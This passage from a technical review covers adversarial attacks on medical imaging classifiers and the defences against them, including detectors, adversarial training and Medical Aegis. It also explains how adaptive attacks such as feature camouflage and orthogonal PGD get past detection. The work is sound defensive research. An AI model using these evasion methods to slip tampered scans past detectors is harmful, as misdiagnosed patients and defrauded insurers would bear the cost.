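By these estimates, a hospital with 1,000 scans a day could go from 100 false alarms a day to nearly 800 after replacing a scanner. The result for children may be partly due to differences in equipment, since the child and adult X-rays came from separate collections.

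The two results for a new slide scanner differ greatly in the last layer (58.6% and 92.6%). Gutbrod and colleagues trained their network on the diagnostic task, which may have removed scanner differences from its final features. The general-purpose transformer was not trained to ignore these differences. If this explanation is right, detectors built on general-purpose models will produce more false alarms of this kind.

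Earlier layers respond to edges and colours, which a new scanner changes directly. Gutbrod and colleagues think this explains much of the multi-layer detector's success, and they call its results potentially misleading. They fitted its layer weights to examples of unfamiliar images. A tampering detector's weights are fitted to attacks instead, so it might give the early layers little weight and react less to a new scanner.

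The choice of layers therefore involves a trade-off. Early layers are worth monitoring because Sabour and colleagues' attack imitated a guide image much less well there, but a harmless change of equipment can also stand out in them. The best layer also depends on the change being detected. Anthony and Kamnitsas found that pacemakers were easiest to detect at one depth and sex differences at another, and they suggest separate detectors at several depths. If four independent detectors each have a 10% false-alarm rate and any one of them can flag a scan, the combined rate is 34%. Keeping the combined rate at 10% requires a rate of 2.6% for each detector.

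### Features that identify the hospital

Pathology foundation models turn small patches of a tissue slide into features that developers can use to build many classifiers. Laboratories stain tissue differently and use different scanners, so slides can differ even when the disease is the same. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) measured how strongly the features of ten such models depend on where a slide came from.

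Researchers collected 2,000 patches covering five cancer types and five medical centres, and found each patch's 50 nearest neighbours in each model's feature space. Their robustness index divides the number of neighbours with the same cancer type by the number from the same centre. If 24 neighbours share the cancer type and 30 share the centre, the index is 0.8. Virchow2 was the only model to score above 1, at 1.2.

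A simple classifier identified the centre from the features with 93% to 99% accuracy, but the cancer type with only 69% to 83%. Each slide supplied ten patches, and de Jong and colleagues don't say whether they kept these together when they divided the data. The classifier may therefore have partly recognised individual slides, which would somewhat inflate its accuracy for the centre.

They didn't test an attack detector, but their result suggests how one could raise false alarms. Suppose a hospital fits a Mahalanobis detector to 2,048 uncorrelated Gaussian features from its own clean scans. The squared distance averages 2,048, and a threshold of about 2,130 passes 90% of the scans. At a second hospital, every feature is shifted by 0.22 standard deviations. No single feature looks abnormal, but together the shifts raise the average squared distance to about 2,147. The detector would flag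 about 60% of the second hospital's clean scans.

Larger studies confirm that features depend on the medical centre. *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) found robustness deficits in all 20 models it tested, using data from 34 centres. Correcting the features reduced the resulting diagnostic errors but didn't eliminate them. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports model robustness scores from 0.463 to 0.877. Further training can help. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports gains for every model it tested, with scores moving towards 0.9.

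*Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, a study of soft-tissue tumours, is more encouraging. Several models performed well despite changes in stain and scanner, particularly when the training data included a few slides with varied staining. But the study measured the models' performance, and a diagnosis can stay correct while the features shift in directions that affect the Mahalanobis distance but not the class scores.

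A developer could fit one detector to scans from many hospitals, which should reduce these false alarms. The detector would then have to accept a wider range of features, which would make attacks easier to hide. Fitting a separate detector for each hospital avoids this problem but requires enough clean scans from each one.

### Unfamiliar disease

Yao and colleagues tested whether HFC's penalty could also be used as a detector's score. They measured the distance from an image's last-layer features to the nearest cluster of normal features, and compared this distance between clean images and copies with artificial lesions. They made each lesion by randomly deforming an ellipse, filling it with filtered noise, blurring its edges and placing it at a random position.

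| Artificial lesions | AUC, fundus | AUC, chest X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| 2 small | 87.4% | 94.4% |
| 6 small | 94.6% | 98.1% |
| 1 medium | 84.9% | 94.8% |
| 4 medium | 95.5% | 99.5% |
| 1 large | 91.9% | 98.1% |
| 3 large | 97.2% | 99.7% |

Nobody had optimised these lesions to fool the classifier, but they produced unusual features just as ordinary attacks do, so a high score doesn't prove that someone tampered with a scan. Camouflaged attacks minimise this same distance. A hospital that relied on it could therefore flag an honest patient with a strange lesion and accept a fraudulent scan.

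However, random shapes are a poor substitute for real disease. They can appear where no disease would, and real diseases often resemble one another. Yao and colleagues also left out images in which the lesion changed the diagnosis, up to 10% of the X-rays in one test. Those lesions matter most to patients, and they may also have changed the features most.

Results on real diseases are much weaker. Di Salvo and colleagues treated melanocytic skin lesions, such as moles and melanomas, as unfamiliar and another broad group of skin lesions as familiar. Mahalanobis distance separated the two groups with an AUC of only 57.2%. They had 1,535 training images, which may have made the task harder. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), a survey, also describes Mahalanobis methods as generally good at detecting a change of context but poor at detecting new classes.

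Other studies can make disease detection look easier than it is, because patients with a new disease often also come from a different hospital. In Gutbrod and colleagues' slides, the multi-layer detector almost perfectly separated cells that differed in type, species, scanner and institution. It did much worse on a different cell type from the same species, scanner and institution.

A rare disease will sometimes cause a false alarm about tampering, but often it will cause no alarm. The classifier will then give the patient one of the diagnoses it was trained on, and the detector will not prevent the mistake.

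### What to do with a flagged scan

Gutbrod and colleagues mention discarding unreliable predictions or referring the scan for human review. A hospital could also scan the patient again or compare the file with the scanner's original. The table shows what each response would usually reveal.

| Cause of the flag | Doctor reads the scan | Staff scan the patient again | Staff compare the file with the original |
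|---|---|---|---|
| Someone altered the file | Diagnosis usually correct, tampering invisible | Flag disappears | Files differ |
| New scanner | Diagnosis usually correct | Flag returns | Files match |
| Temporary artefact, such as movement | Doctor may see the artefact | Flag usually disappears | Files match |
| Rare disease | Doctor may recognise it | Flag returns | Files match |

Having a doctor read the scan protects the patient best because it works regardless of why the detector raised the alarm. But it is a poor way to find attackers, because a doctor who disagrees with the classifier may have found either an attack or an ordinary mistake, and mistakes are far more common. Yao and colleagues' X-ray classifier has an 8.6% error rate, so it would misdiagnose about 860 of 10,000 clean X-rays, compared with one attack at the hypothetical rate used above.

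Comparing the flagged scan with the stored original is the best way to confirm tampering, and software can do this for every flagged scan. If the files differ, running the original through the classifier shows whether the difference changed the diagnosis, which separates a harmful alteration from harmless compression. The method fails if the attacker also controls the stored original or interferes before the scan is captured.

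Retaking a flagged image is reasonable for a photograph of the skin or retina, but a second CT scan exposes the patient to more radiation. A retake also proves little when the person suspected of tampering operates the camera. An insurer would then have to send the patient to another practice, where different equipment could itself cause the detector to flag the new image.

A hospital should also record how often each scanner triggers alarms. If alarms suddenly rise across all of one scanner's images, the cause is probably new equipment or settings, which staff can check without recalling patients. An insurer should be equally careful about a practice with many flagged images, since the only cause may be an unusual camera. Comparing the practice's new images with its own earlier ones would be fairer than comparing them with everyone else's, provided the earlier images are genuine.

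## Training classifiers whose features are harder to move

A detector does not change the classifier, so altering each pixel by one intensity level can still move a medical classifier's features a long way, which is the weakness that camouflage exploits. A developer can instead try to train a classifier whose features move less. This makes it harder to cause a wrong diagnosis and even harder to hide the attack from a detector, because the attacker has to move the features into the normal range of the wrong class, not just across the boundary between the classes.

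In the earlier example with two features, an image of class 0 has A = 0.4 and B = 3.0, and normal images of class 1 lie around A = 3 and B = 2, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each feature. An attacker must move the image's features by about 1.0 to change the diagnosis, and by about 2.8 to reach the centre of class 1. If the attacker can move the features by at most 0.9, the attack fails. If the limit is 1.5, the attack can change the diagnosis, but the features stay at least 2.6 standard deviations from the centre. If the features are Gaussian, a Mahalanobis detector for class 1 with a 10% false-alarm rate would have a threshold of about 2.1 standard deviations, so it would flag them.

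Training should reduce how far an attack can move the features relative to the distance between the classes. Halving every feature would halve both the movement and the distance, so the same attack would still work. Hardening the features protects borderline scans least, because they need to move only a little to cross the decision boundary.

### The inner search and the outer update

The usual way to harden a classifier is adversarial training, which Dong and colleagues write as a minimisation around a maximisation:

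min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of loss(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Here θ stands for the classifier's parameters, x for a training image, y for its correct diagnosis and δ for the perturbation. The inner step searches for the δ within the budget that raises the loss most. The outer step then updates θ to lower the loss on the perturbed images.

Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, used a perturbation budget of 0.005, or about 1.3 of 256 intensity levels. For each batch of 64 images, they ran ten steps of PGD with a step size of 0.0025, then updated the network using the correct diagnoses. PGD has to run again for every batch because each update changes which perturbations are effective.

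Han and colleagues also show why this makes the classifier less sensitive. If the perturbation is small and follows the sign of the gradient, then

loss(x + δ) ≈ loss(x) + ε · Σ |∂loss/∂xᵢ|

This is the same kind of sum over all pixels that produced the increase of 588w in the linear example at the start. Lowering the loss on attacked images therefore also lowers the influence of individual pixels. But the formula contains only the loss, so features can still move in directions that don't affect the diagnosis.

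### Results on medical images

Dong and colleagues trained ResNet-18 classifiers with a budget of 8/255 and attacked them at several budgets. They attacked the two-class fundus and skin classifiers with AutoAttack, a combination of several strong attacks, and the X-ray classifier, which detects 14 diseases, with PGD. The table compares ordinary with adversarial training, with results in percent.

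| Images and measure | Clean | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fundus, accuracy | 71.3 → 58.8 | 12.8 → 57.5 | 0.0 → 52.3 | 0.0 → 42.1 |
| Skin, accuracy | 64.9 → 61.2 | 36.9 → 57.9 | 8.4 → 48.4 | 1.6 → 34.8 |
| Chest X-ray, AUC | 71.0 → 71.4 | 23.3 → 67.1 | 14.0 → 53.1 | 11.7 → 35.5 |

The improvement under attack is large, but the fundus result of 58.8% is not far above guessing between two classes. A classifier that gave every patient the same diagnosis would be perfectly robust, because no attack could change its output. MART, another variant of adversarial training, kept 54.6% accuracy on fundus images attacked at 2/255, but it had only 55.0% on clean ones.

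Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for the lost accuracy in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*. They attacked each training image until an ordinary classifier assigned it to a random class, then labelled it with that class. To a doctor, these images would look unchanged but mislabelled. Yet a new classifier trained only on them correctly diagnosed, averaged over the classes, 81.6% of unaltered pneumonia X-rays and 59.2% of unaltered tissue images, a task where guessing gives 11%. The faint patterns that attacks manipulate therefore carry real diagnostic information, and a classifier that learns to ignore them loses that information.

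Mouton and colleagues also trained classifiers adversarially at 4/255. This lowered accuracy on clean images from 88.6% to 76.1% for tissue and from 82.9% to 72.6% for cross-sectional scans of the retina. Across all five of their datasets, the adversarially trained classifiers kept 57% to 74% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, while the accuracy of ordinary classifiers fell to almost zero. But the images were only 32 by 32 pixels, and a larger image probably helps an attacker by providing more pixels to change.

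The hardened classifiers were also more accurate on images with blur, noise and similar corruptions on four of the five datasets. On the retinal scans, accuracy rose from 27.7% to 60.9%. If their features also move less, a detector might raise fewer false alarms after a change of scanner, but Mouton and colleagues measured only accuracy and used artificial corruptions.

### Separate normalisation for clean and attacked images

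Han and colleagues tried to avoid losing accuracy on clean images by changing the batch normalisation layers, which rescale features using their mean and spread. They gave a ResNet-50 two sets of these layers, one for clean images and one for attacked ones. They shared all other parameters between the two kinds of image and trained the network to minimise the sum of the clean and attacked losses.

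On small sets of knee MRI slices and lung CT patches, ordinary adversarial training significantly lowered the AUC on clean images, and adding the second set of layers eliminated this loss. With 191,027 chest X-rays, ordinary adversarial training lowered the AUC less. Han and colleagues conclude that the hardened network matches a standard one, but they tested it on 202 X-rays and counted a difference as significant only at p < 0.001, so they could easily have missed a small loss. On 22,433 X-rays from another institution, the hardened network did slightly worse than the standard one for several findings, including enlarged hearts.

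A more serious difficulty is that a clinic doesn't know which scans are attacked. Han and colleagues attribute the robustness to the layers for attacked images. The layers for clean images preserve accuracy because training smooths their loss less. If every scan passes through the layers for clean images, good accuracy isn't evidence of robustness. Choosing the right layers for each scan would require a detector.

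### Penalties, filters and bounded features

Other defences act on the features directly. One approach adds a penalty for the distance between the features φ of a clean image and those of its attacked copy:

loss(x, y) + β · ‖φ(x) − φ(x + δ)‖²

The constant β sets how much stability matters compared with accuracy. Mouton and colleagues used a related method, TRADES, which penalises changes in the class probabilities instead. A penalty on feature movement can limit movements that leave the diagnosis unchanged, but training can also lower the penalty by shrinking all the features. The developer has to prevent this, for instance by measuring movement relative to the features' normal spread.

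Filtering is meant to restore features after an attack has moved them. Dong and colleagues describe a 2019 defence for X-rays and skin images that inserts an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs features. The defence also encourages the classifier to keep its features stable under attack. An autoencoder that has learned to reproduce normal features may remove the extreme values left by PGD. But camouflaged features already look normal, so they could pass through the filter much as they pass a detector.

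Small changes to the architecture can limit extreme values too. According to Dong and colleagues, Taghanaki and colleagues (2019) replaced max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in a small area, with average-pooling. If four values are all 1 and an attack raises one of them to 5, the maximum rises to 5 but the average rises only to 2.

Taghanaki and colleagues limit features in another way, using a radial basis function such as exp(−d²), where d is the distance between the features and a learned centre. The function's output never exceeds 1, so one huge feature cannot dominate the class score. But the function is almost flat far from the centre, so its gradient there is close to zero and a gradient-based attack can fail even when adversarial examples exist. Dong and colleagues list SPSA among the attacks for the 2019 work, which is a useful check because SPSA estimates the gradient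 from the classifier's outputs.

Two later studies combine several methods, which makes their results hard to interpret. *Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems* (2025) reports that a combination of adversarial training, image filters and feature denoising blocked 72% of adversarial inputs, but that figure doesn't show how much the denoising contributed. *Enhancing resilience against adversarial attacks in medical imaging* (2024) applies adversarial training to features that a ResNet has already extracted from chest X-rays, and claims to retain over 90% of performance. The ResNet seems to have been trained only on clean images, in which case the method makes the final decision harder to change but leaves the features as easy to move as before.

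An ordinary white-box attack on a hardened classifier already targets the defence, since there is no separate detector to fool. This holds only if the attack passes through every added filter and the filters don't block its gradient. AutoAttack is a good check because it includes a search that needs no gradient. Dong and colleagues and Mouton and colleagues used it on adversarially trained classifiers, while Han and colleagues relied on PGD. For feature-level defences, Dong and colleagues list mostly standard attacks, and evidence of attacks designed around a particular filter or penalty is hard to find. Tests of HFC against hardened medical classifiers are also hard to find, so the idea that hardening hinders camouflage still rests mainly on geometric arguments.

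### Smaller networks and transformers

With adversarial training, the evidence favors larger networks. Dong and colleagues compared a large Wide-ResNet with the lightweight MobileNetV2 on fundus images with several grades of disease. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, accuracy fell from 57.9% to 41.5% for the Wide-ResNet and from 44.9% to 24.2% for MobileNetV2, so the larger network was more accurate under attack and also lost less accuracy. This contrasts with the view of Ma and colleagues, who blamed the fragility of medical classifiers on oversized networks, which suggests using smaller ones.

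These two networks differ in more than size. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison, using everyday photographs. Three hardened transformers of the same design, with 26, 46 and 104 million parameters, kept 43.1%, 47.0% and 49.6% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. Ma and colleagues' explanation could still hold for ordinary training, but choosing a small network doesn't look like a promising defence.

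Vision transformers might be harder to attack even without special training. In *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022) trained a ResNet and a vision transformer to distinguish three types of kidney cancer on tissue slides. They attacked both using PGD with ε = 0.0015, which is less than half an intensity level. The table gives each classifier's AUC in percent.

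| Training | ResNet, clean | ResNet, attacked | Transformer, clean | Transformer, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.0 | 42.9 | 95.8 | 82.7 |
| Adversarial | 95.4 | 93.2 | 93.8 | 90.6 |

Images of the same cancer type lay closer together in the transformer's feature space than in the ResNet's, and different types lay further apart. The attack disrupted this arrangement less in the transformer. The transformer's gradients were also smaller.

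In Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues' tests on individual image tiles, PGD succeeded 50.2% of the time against the ordinary ResNet and 14.4% against the ordinary transformer. This 3.5-fold difference doesn't support their claim that transformers are "orders of magnitude" more robust. At ε = 0.1, the rates were 64.0% and 60.9%, although PGD should fool an undefended ResNet almost every time with such a large budget. The same attack also succeeded more often against the hardened ResNet (72.4%) than against the ordinary one. The attacks at this budget were therefore probably badly tuned, and bad tuning could also explain part of the transformer's advantage at smaller budgets.

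Transformers don't have the advantage everywhere. On skin images, *Exploring Adversarial Watermarking in Transformer-Based Models* found an ordinary transformer more vulnerable than ResNet-50 and VGG16. Adversarial training seems to matter more than the choice between a transformer and a convolutional network. After adversarial training, the ResNet had the higher AUC under attack on kidney slides. On everyday photographs, a convolutional network had 50.1% accuracy under AutoAttack and a transformer of similar size had 49.5%, with both at 73.4% on clean images.

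### Models that answer questions about scans

In *SafeMed-R1*, Pramana, Ray and colleagues (2025) applied adversarial training to Qwen3-VL-4B, a vision-language model, using about 89,000 pairs of medical images and questions. They attacked the model while it learned from example answers and again during reinforcement learning, which rewarded sound reasoning. Under PGD attacks, the version that writes out its reasoning answered 84.5% of questions correctly, compared with 25.1% after ordinary training. On clean images, it answered 91.5% correctly, compared with 94.3% after ordinary training.

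The training attack used five steps and a budget of 0.01. According to the listed settings, it perturbed the model's input embeddings, which are the numbers the model converts its input into, so 0.01 may not correspond to any fixed change in pixel values. Pramana and colleagues don't state the budget of the test attack, and they acknowledge that they didn't test adaptive attacks. They also describe randomised smoothing, which takes a majority vote over noisy copies of an image. This method can guarantee that the answer stays the same within a certain distance, but they report no guaranteed distances.

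### What hardening costs

Hardening a classifier lowers its accuracy on clean images, so it reduces total errors only if attacks are common enough. Dong and colleagues' hardened skin classifier loses 3.7 percentage points on clean images and gains 21.0 on images attacked at 1/255, so it makes fewer errors overall only when attackers alter more than about 15% of images. For the fundus classifier, the threshold is 22%. At a hypothetical rate of one attack in 10,000 scans, hardening either classifier would cause far more errors than it prevented. Errors caused by fraud may be more harmful than ordinary ones, but they would have to be well over a thousand times more harmful for hardening to do more good than harm at that rate.

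Adversarial training can sometimes avoid reducing accuracy on clean images. A variant called HAT raised the skin classifier's clean accuracy to 68.6%, compared with 64.9% for ordinary training, and scored 63.2% under AutoAttack at 1/255. On chest X-rays, training with a perturbation budget of 4/255 instead of 8/255 raised clean AUC from 71.4% to 73.6% but slightly reduced robustness. Dong and colleagues also describe a method that adjusts the budget for each training image so that overly strong attacks don't distort the boundary between diagnoses.

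The number of labelled scans is a tighter constraint. Han and colleagues trained on 1%, 10% and all of their X-rays, and for most findings their network with two sets of normalisation layers kept improving as the data grew. For pneumonia, which appears in only 2.4% of the X-rays, the adversarially trained networks were less accurate and less stable than the standard one. Adversarial training may therefore reduce performance most on rare diseases. Dong and colleagues cite evidence that pretraining on unlabelled medical images helps on small datasets.

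The extra computation falls mainly on the developer, because the finished classifier diagnoses a scan as quickly as before. A ten-step search adds ten forward and backward passes through the network for every batch, so a straightforward implementation takes about 11 times as much computation as ordinary training. Some versions need less. *Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems* reports a factor of 1.8, and SafeMed-R1 took 192 hours per type of image instead of 144.

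Training a classifier to resist one kind of change does not reliably protect it against others. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues used PGD for adversarial training, then tested their classifiers with AdvDrop, which removes fine detail from an image instead of adding a perturbation. At AdvDrop's strongest setting, adversarial training raised the attack's success rate from 55.8% to 75.8% of tiles for ResNet and from 45.1% to 64.4% for the transformer, but lowered it from 70.0% to 51.6% for BiT, another convolutional network. Pal and colleagues' classifier was only slightly better than guessing on their regenerated X-rays, even after adversarial training.

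## Defences that combine hardened features with detection

Adversarial images should be harder to camouflage when a classifier's features are harder to move. *Medical Aegis* (Yao, He and Zhou, 2021) uses this idea to defend medical classifiers. All three researchers had also helped to develop HFC, which they included in their tests.

### Compressing the image

Medical Aegis has two parts, called the Cushion and the Shield. The Cushion applies ordinary JPEG compression to every image before classification, which removes much of the fine detail that conceals perturbations.

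Yao and colleagues measured its effect by repeating their stress test on a ResNet-50 for fundus images, with a budget of 4/256. The table shows how much the attack raised the average feature in five layers, compared with clean images. A lower JPEG quality means stronger compression.

| Compression | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 10 | Layer 15 | Penultimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +7% | +32% | +73% | +210% | +481% |
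| JPEG, quality 90 | +0.3% | +14% | +26% | +92% | +199% |
| JPEG, quality 70 | −0.5% | +5% | +6% | +30% | +54% |

JPEG compression rounds numbers, so it gives an attacker no useful gradient. The stress test therefore used backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which compresses the image normally but computes the gradient using a smooth substitute function. This approximate gradient can point in a poor direction, so some of the reduction may come from a weaker attack rather than from features that have become harder to change.

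### A detector trained on attacks against itself

Attacks change the features in early layers much less than those in late layers, even without compression, so an attacker should find it harder to remove traces from the early layers. The Shield uses this difference through a set of neural networks, one for each diagnosis, that take features from four layers between the start and the end of the classifier. When the classifier returns a diagnosis, the network for that diagnosis gives the features a score S, with higher scores for features that look cleaner.

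To train the network for "diseased", the developers take images of healthy patients and use PGD to change the pixels so that S rises as far as possible. They then adjust the network to lower

loss = −log σ(S(clean)) − log(1 − σ(S(attacked)))

where σ converts a score into a probability, "clean" is an unaltered image of a diseased patient and "attacked" is an altered image of a healthy one. (The published formula lacks the minus signs, without which training would do the opposite.) The attack starts again after each adjustment, and its budget grows from 1/256 to 16/256 over 25 passes through the data. In the complete system, the training attack also has to work through the compression.

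This training does not change the classifier's own parameters, so it does not reduce diagnostic accuracy. The compression reduces it only slightly. At the quality of 80 that Yao and colleagues chose, a VGG-16's AUC for fundus diagnoses fell from 99.7% to 99.6%.

### What each part contributes

Yao and colleagues used the same fundus and chest X-ray datasets as in their HFC experiments, but gave the adaptive attacks a much larger budget of 16/256. The table gives results in percent for BIM with HFC against the ResNet-50 on fundus images. The complete Medical Aegis is the Shield with compression.

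| Detector | AUC, no compression | AUC, compression | TPR@90, no compression | TPR@90, compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 46.9 | 71.1 | 1.4 | 6.9 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.7 | 75.1 | 0.0 | 16.3 |
| LID | 76.0 | 89.6 | 27.1 | 68.1 |
| Neural networks | 56.5 | 67.9 | 29.4 | 49.3 |
| Shield | 99.0 | 100 | 97.6 | 100 |

Compression helped all the older detectors but made none of them reliable, while the Shield caught nearly every attack by itself. The gain for Mahalanobis distance is misleading because, without compression, reversing its ranking would raise the AUC to 99.3%. Compression seems to remove an obvious sign of the attack by keeping HFC from making features look too typical.

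Unlike HFC, the strongest attack in the study uses the Shield's score. It has access to all the Shield's parameters and adds the score to the CW loss. As printed, this objective would make the image look more suspicious, but the attack lowered the AUC, so the sign in the formula is probably a misprint. For this attack, the table shows the worse result of two versions, one of which reduces its step size halfway through. All AUCs in the table are in percent.

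| Classifier and images | Shield, HFC | Shield, informed attack | Medical Aegis, HFC | Medical Aegis, informed attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, fundus | 97.7 | 90.6 | 99.9 | 98.7 |
| ResNet-50, X-ray | 96.8 | 90.2 | 100 | 100 |
| VGG-16, fundus | 98.5 | 92.0 | 100 | 100 |
| VGG-16, X-ray | 99.0 | 91.0 | 100 | 99.7 |

Compression matters more here than it did against HFC. Yao and colleagues give no detection rate at a fixed threshold for the informed attack, but an AUC of 98.7% guarantees that the detector catches at least 87% of attacks at a 10% false-alarm rate. An AUC of 90.2% guarantees a detection rate of only 2%, although the real rate is probably much higher. The paper also doesn't report how many of these attacks changed the diagnosis.

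They then trained separate Shields on single layers of the VGG-16. Under the informed attack on fundus images, the AUC was 99.9% for layer 3 and 97.8% for layer 6, but 36.2% for layer 9 and 41.9% for layer 12. This result suggests that the penultimate layer, which most medical detectors use, is a poor choice for detecting attacks by someone who knows about the detector.

### Reasons to doubt the perfect scores

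Medical Aegis did worst against an attack that ignores the detector. Its AUC on fundus images was 92.3% with the ResNet-50 and 93.6% with the VGG-16 under what appears to be the original CW attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification. The Shield without compression did better, at 97.7% and 97.0%. Yao and colleagues guess that the training overfits to adaptive attacks. It may also overfit to large perturbations, since it ended at a budget of 16/256. They report adaptive attacks only at that budget, and an informed attacker who used smaller perturbations might do better.

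Tramèr's reduction from detectors to classifiers is another reason for caution. On X-rays, an AUC that rounds to 100.0% means the detector misses at most 0.5% of attacks at a 10% false-alarm rate. If the ResNet-50 misdiagnosed 8.6% of clean X-rays, as in the HFC experiments, Medical Aegis's result would imply that a classifier exists with at least 81% accuracy under any attack at 8/256. The same calculation gives at least 75% for fundus images.

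Adversarial training has not come close to this result on medical images. Mouton and colleagues' hardened classifiers kept 57% to 74% accuracy at half that budget, and Dong and colleagues' hardened fundus classifier kept 42.1% at 8/255, although its task was harder. It is more likely that a better attack exists than that Medical Aegis is a breakthrough.

### A hardened classifier with a density model

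In *Defending against adversarial attacks on medical imaging AI system, classification or detection?*, Li, Pan and Zhu harden the classifier itself and then model its clean features. They used OCT scans, which show the retina in cross-section, with three diseases and a normal class. A ResNet-18 trained on 4,000 labelled scans and 1,000 unlabelled ones. For the unlabelled scans, the classifier's own diagnoses served as labels. The training minimised

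loss on labelled scans + 5 × loss on unlabelled scans

with FGSM perturbations of 0.001 to 0.003 in both terms, which is less than one intensity level. The detector then fits a Gaussian mixture to each class's penultimate features and rejects scans with a low density.

Li, Pan and Zhu tested the system on 1,000 clean scans and copies of them attacked with PGD. To calculate the risk score, they added the number of misdiagnosed scans that passed the detector, whether clean or attacked, to the number of clean scans it rejected, then divided the total by 1,000.

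| Training | PGD budget | Correct under attack | Risk, no detector | Risk, detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.005 | 11.5% | 0.965 | 0.892 |
| Adversarial, labelled scans only | 0.005 | 42% | 0.647 | 0.634 |
| Adversarial, all scans | 0.005 | 86.4% | 0.223 | 0.215 |
| Adversarial, all scans | 0.01 | 17.5% | 0.912 | 0.450 |

The hardening worked well at a budget of 0.005 but much worse at 0.01, or about 2.6 intensity levels. The detector helped mainly at 0.01, where the harmful attacks it caught outnumbered the correctly diagnosed clean scans it rejected by 462. At 0.005, the difference was only eight, which lowered the hardened classifier's risk by 0.008.

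These figures also put bounds on the detector's performance. Li, Pan and Zhu don't report a false-alarm rate, but only 136 attacks succeeded at 0.005, so the detector rejected at most 128 correctly diagnosed clean scans. If it used the same threshold at 0.01, it caught between 462 and 590 of the 825 attacks that caused a misdiagnosis, and at least 28% got through.

The other result looks much better. The area under the precision-recall curve, roughly the average precision over all detection rates, was 97.3% for the hardened classifier. With a suitable threshold, a detector that good at finding attacks could have lowered the risk by about 0.09 at 0.005. Either the threshold was badly chosen, or the 97.3% measures how well the detector recognises clean scans, in which case guessing would score 88%.

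Li, Pan and Zhu did not test HFC or any other attack aimed at the detector. HFC would be an obvious choice because its penalty is nearly the same as the detector's score, so only the hardening would hinder it.

### Retraining a detector on adaptive attacks

The Shield's training method also works on detectors that don't read the classifier's features. In *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024) use a complete second network that receives the image and labels it clean or attacked. They tested it on CIFAR-10, photographs of house numbers and 50 classes of ImageNet, but not on medical images.

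An attack on both the classifier and the detector has to raise two losses, and a step that raises one can lower the other. Lapid and colleagues use two attacks designed for this problem. Selective PGD attacks only whichever network it hasn't yet fooled. Orthogonal PGD removes the part of each step that would affect the other network. For example, if the classifier's gradient is (1, 0) and the detector's is (3, 4), a step along (0, 4) raises the detector's loss without, to a first approximation, changing the classifier's. The adaptive test in *USAD* (2026), also on everyday photographs, instead combines the classifier's loss and the detector's score in a single objective.

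After ordinary training, all the detectors had an AUC of 100% against PGD. Under orthogonal PGD, the average AUC over six networks fell to 13% on CIFAR-10 and 0% on ImageNet. Lapid and colleagues then trained the detectors further on orthogonal PGD attacks, which raised the average to 98% on CIFAR-10 and 99% on ImageNet. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 dropped from 84% to 1%.

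These tests probably don't find the worst case either. Success rates generally fell as the budget grew, from up to 17% at small budgets to nearly zero at 16/255, which is a sign that the attacks were weak. One possible cause is the step size of 0.03, nearly half of 16/255, which may be too coarse to fool two networks at once.

The reduction again implies a classifier more robust than any in Tramèr's comparison. With a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the results at 16/255 would give about 88% accuracy under any attack at 8/255. The best classifier in the comparison reached 79% against perturbations half that size, at 4/255.

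### Following features from layer to layer

Instead of judging each layer's features separately, a detector can measure how they change from one layer to the next. A ResNet computes the features x of each block from those of the previous one by adding a correction r:

xₘ₊₁ = xₘ + rₘ(xₘ)

Karkar, Gallinari and Rakotomamonjy (2023), in *Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics*, reason that an attacked image starts near images of its true class and ends among those of another, so at least one block of the network must correct it differently from a normal image. For each block, they record the average squared size of the correction and its cosine similarity to a list of ones. For instance, the corrections (3, 4) and (4, −3) both have an average squared size of 12.5, but their cosine similarities are 0.99 and 0.14. A random forest then uses these numbers, only 32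 for a network with 16 blocks, to classify the image as attacked or normal.

Karkar and colleagues also train the classifier to use the smallest corrections that still give the right answers. This prepares the features for a detector by making normal images follow more similar paths without constraining attacked ones. It also raised the classifier's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 92.5% to 93.5%.

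Two adaptive attacks on CIFAR-10 started from images that had fooled the classifier but not the detector. One attack used only the final outcome of each attempt. With the specially trained classifier, it got 6.8% of these images past the detector, compared with 16.5% with an ordinary classifier. The other attack searched for a list of corrections that the random forest accepts, then changed the image to produce a similar list. It succeeded for 14% of the images with the specially trained classifier.

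Karkar and colleagues conclude that detection fell from nearly 100% to 85% at worst. Based on their numbers, detection with the ordinary classifier would be about 82%. If the two attacks succeeded on different images, an attacker who tried both would lower detection to about 78% even with the specially trained classifier.

Neither attack seems to have had a fixed limit on the perturbation. A good attack without such a limit can evade any detector, so the low success rates show that these searches worked poorly. Karkar and colleagues expect an attack designed for random forests to do better. Their experiments included no medical images, so it is unknown whether the method works on scans.

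### Adding noise to a scan

Some detectors do not use the classifier's internal features. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, by Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, tests whether random noise changes a diagnosis. The detector adds Gaussian noise to the scan eight times, usually with a standard deviation of 0.03 (about 8 of 256 intensity levels), and takes the median change in the predicted probability. It flags the scan if this change exceeds two standard deviations of the changes in clean scans.

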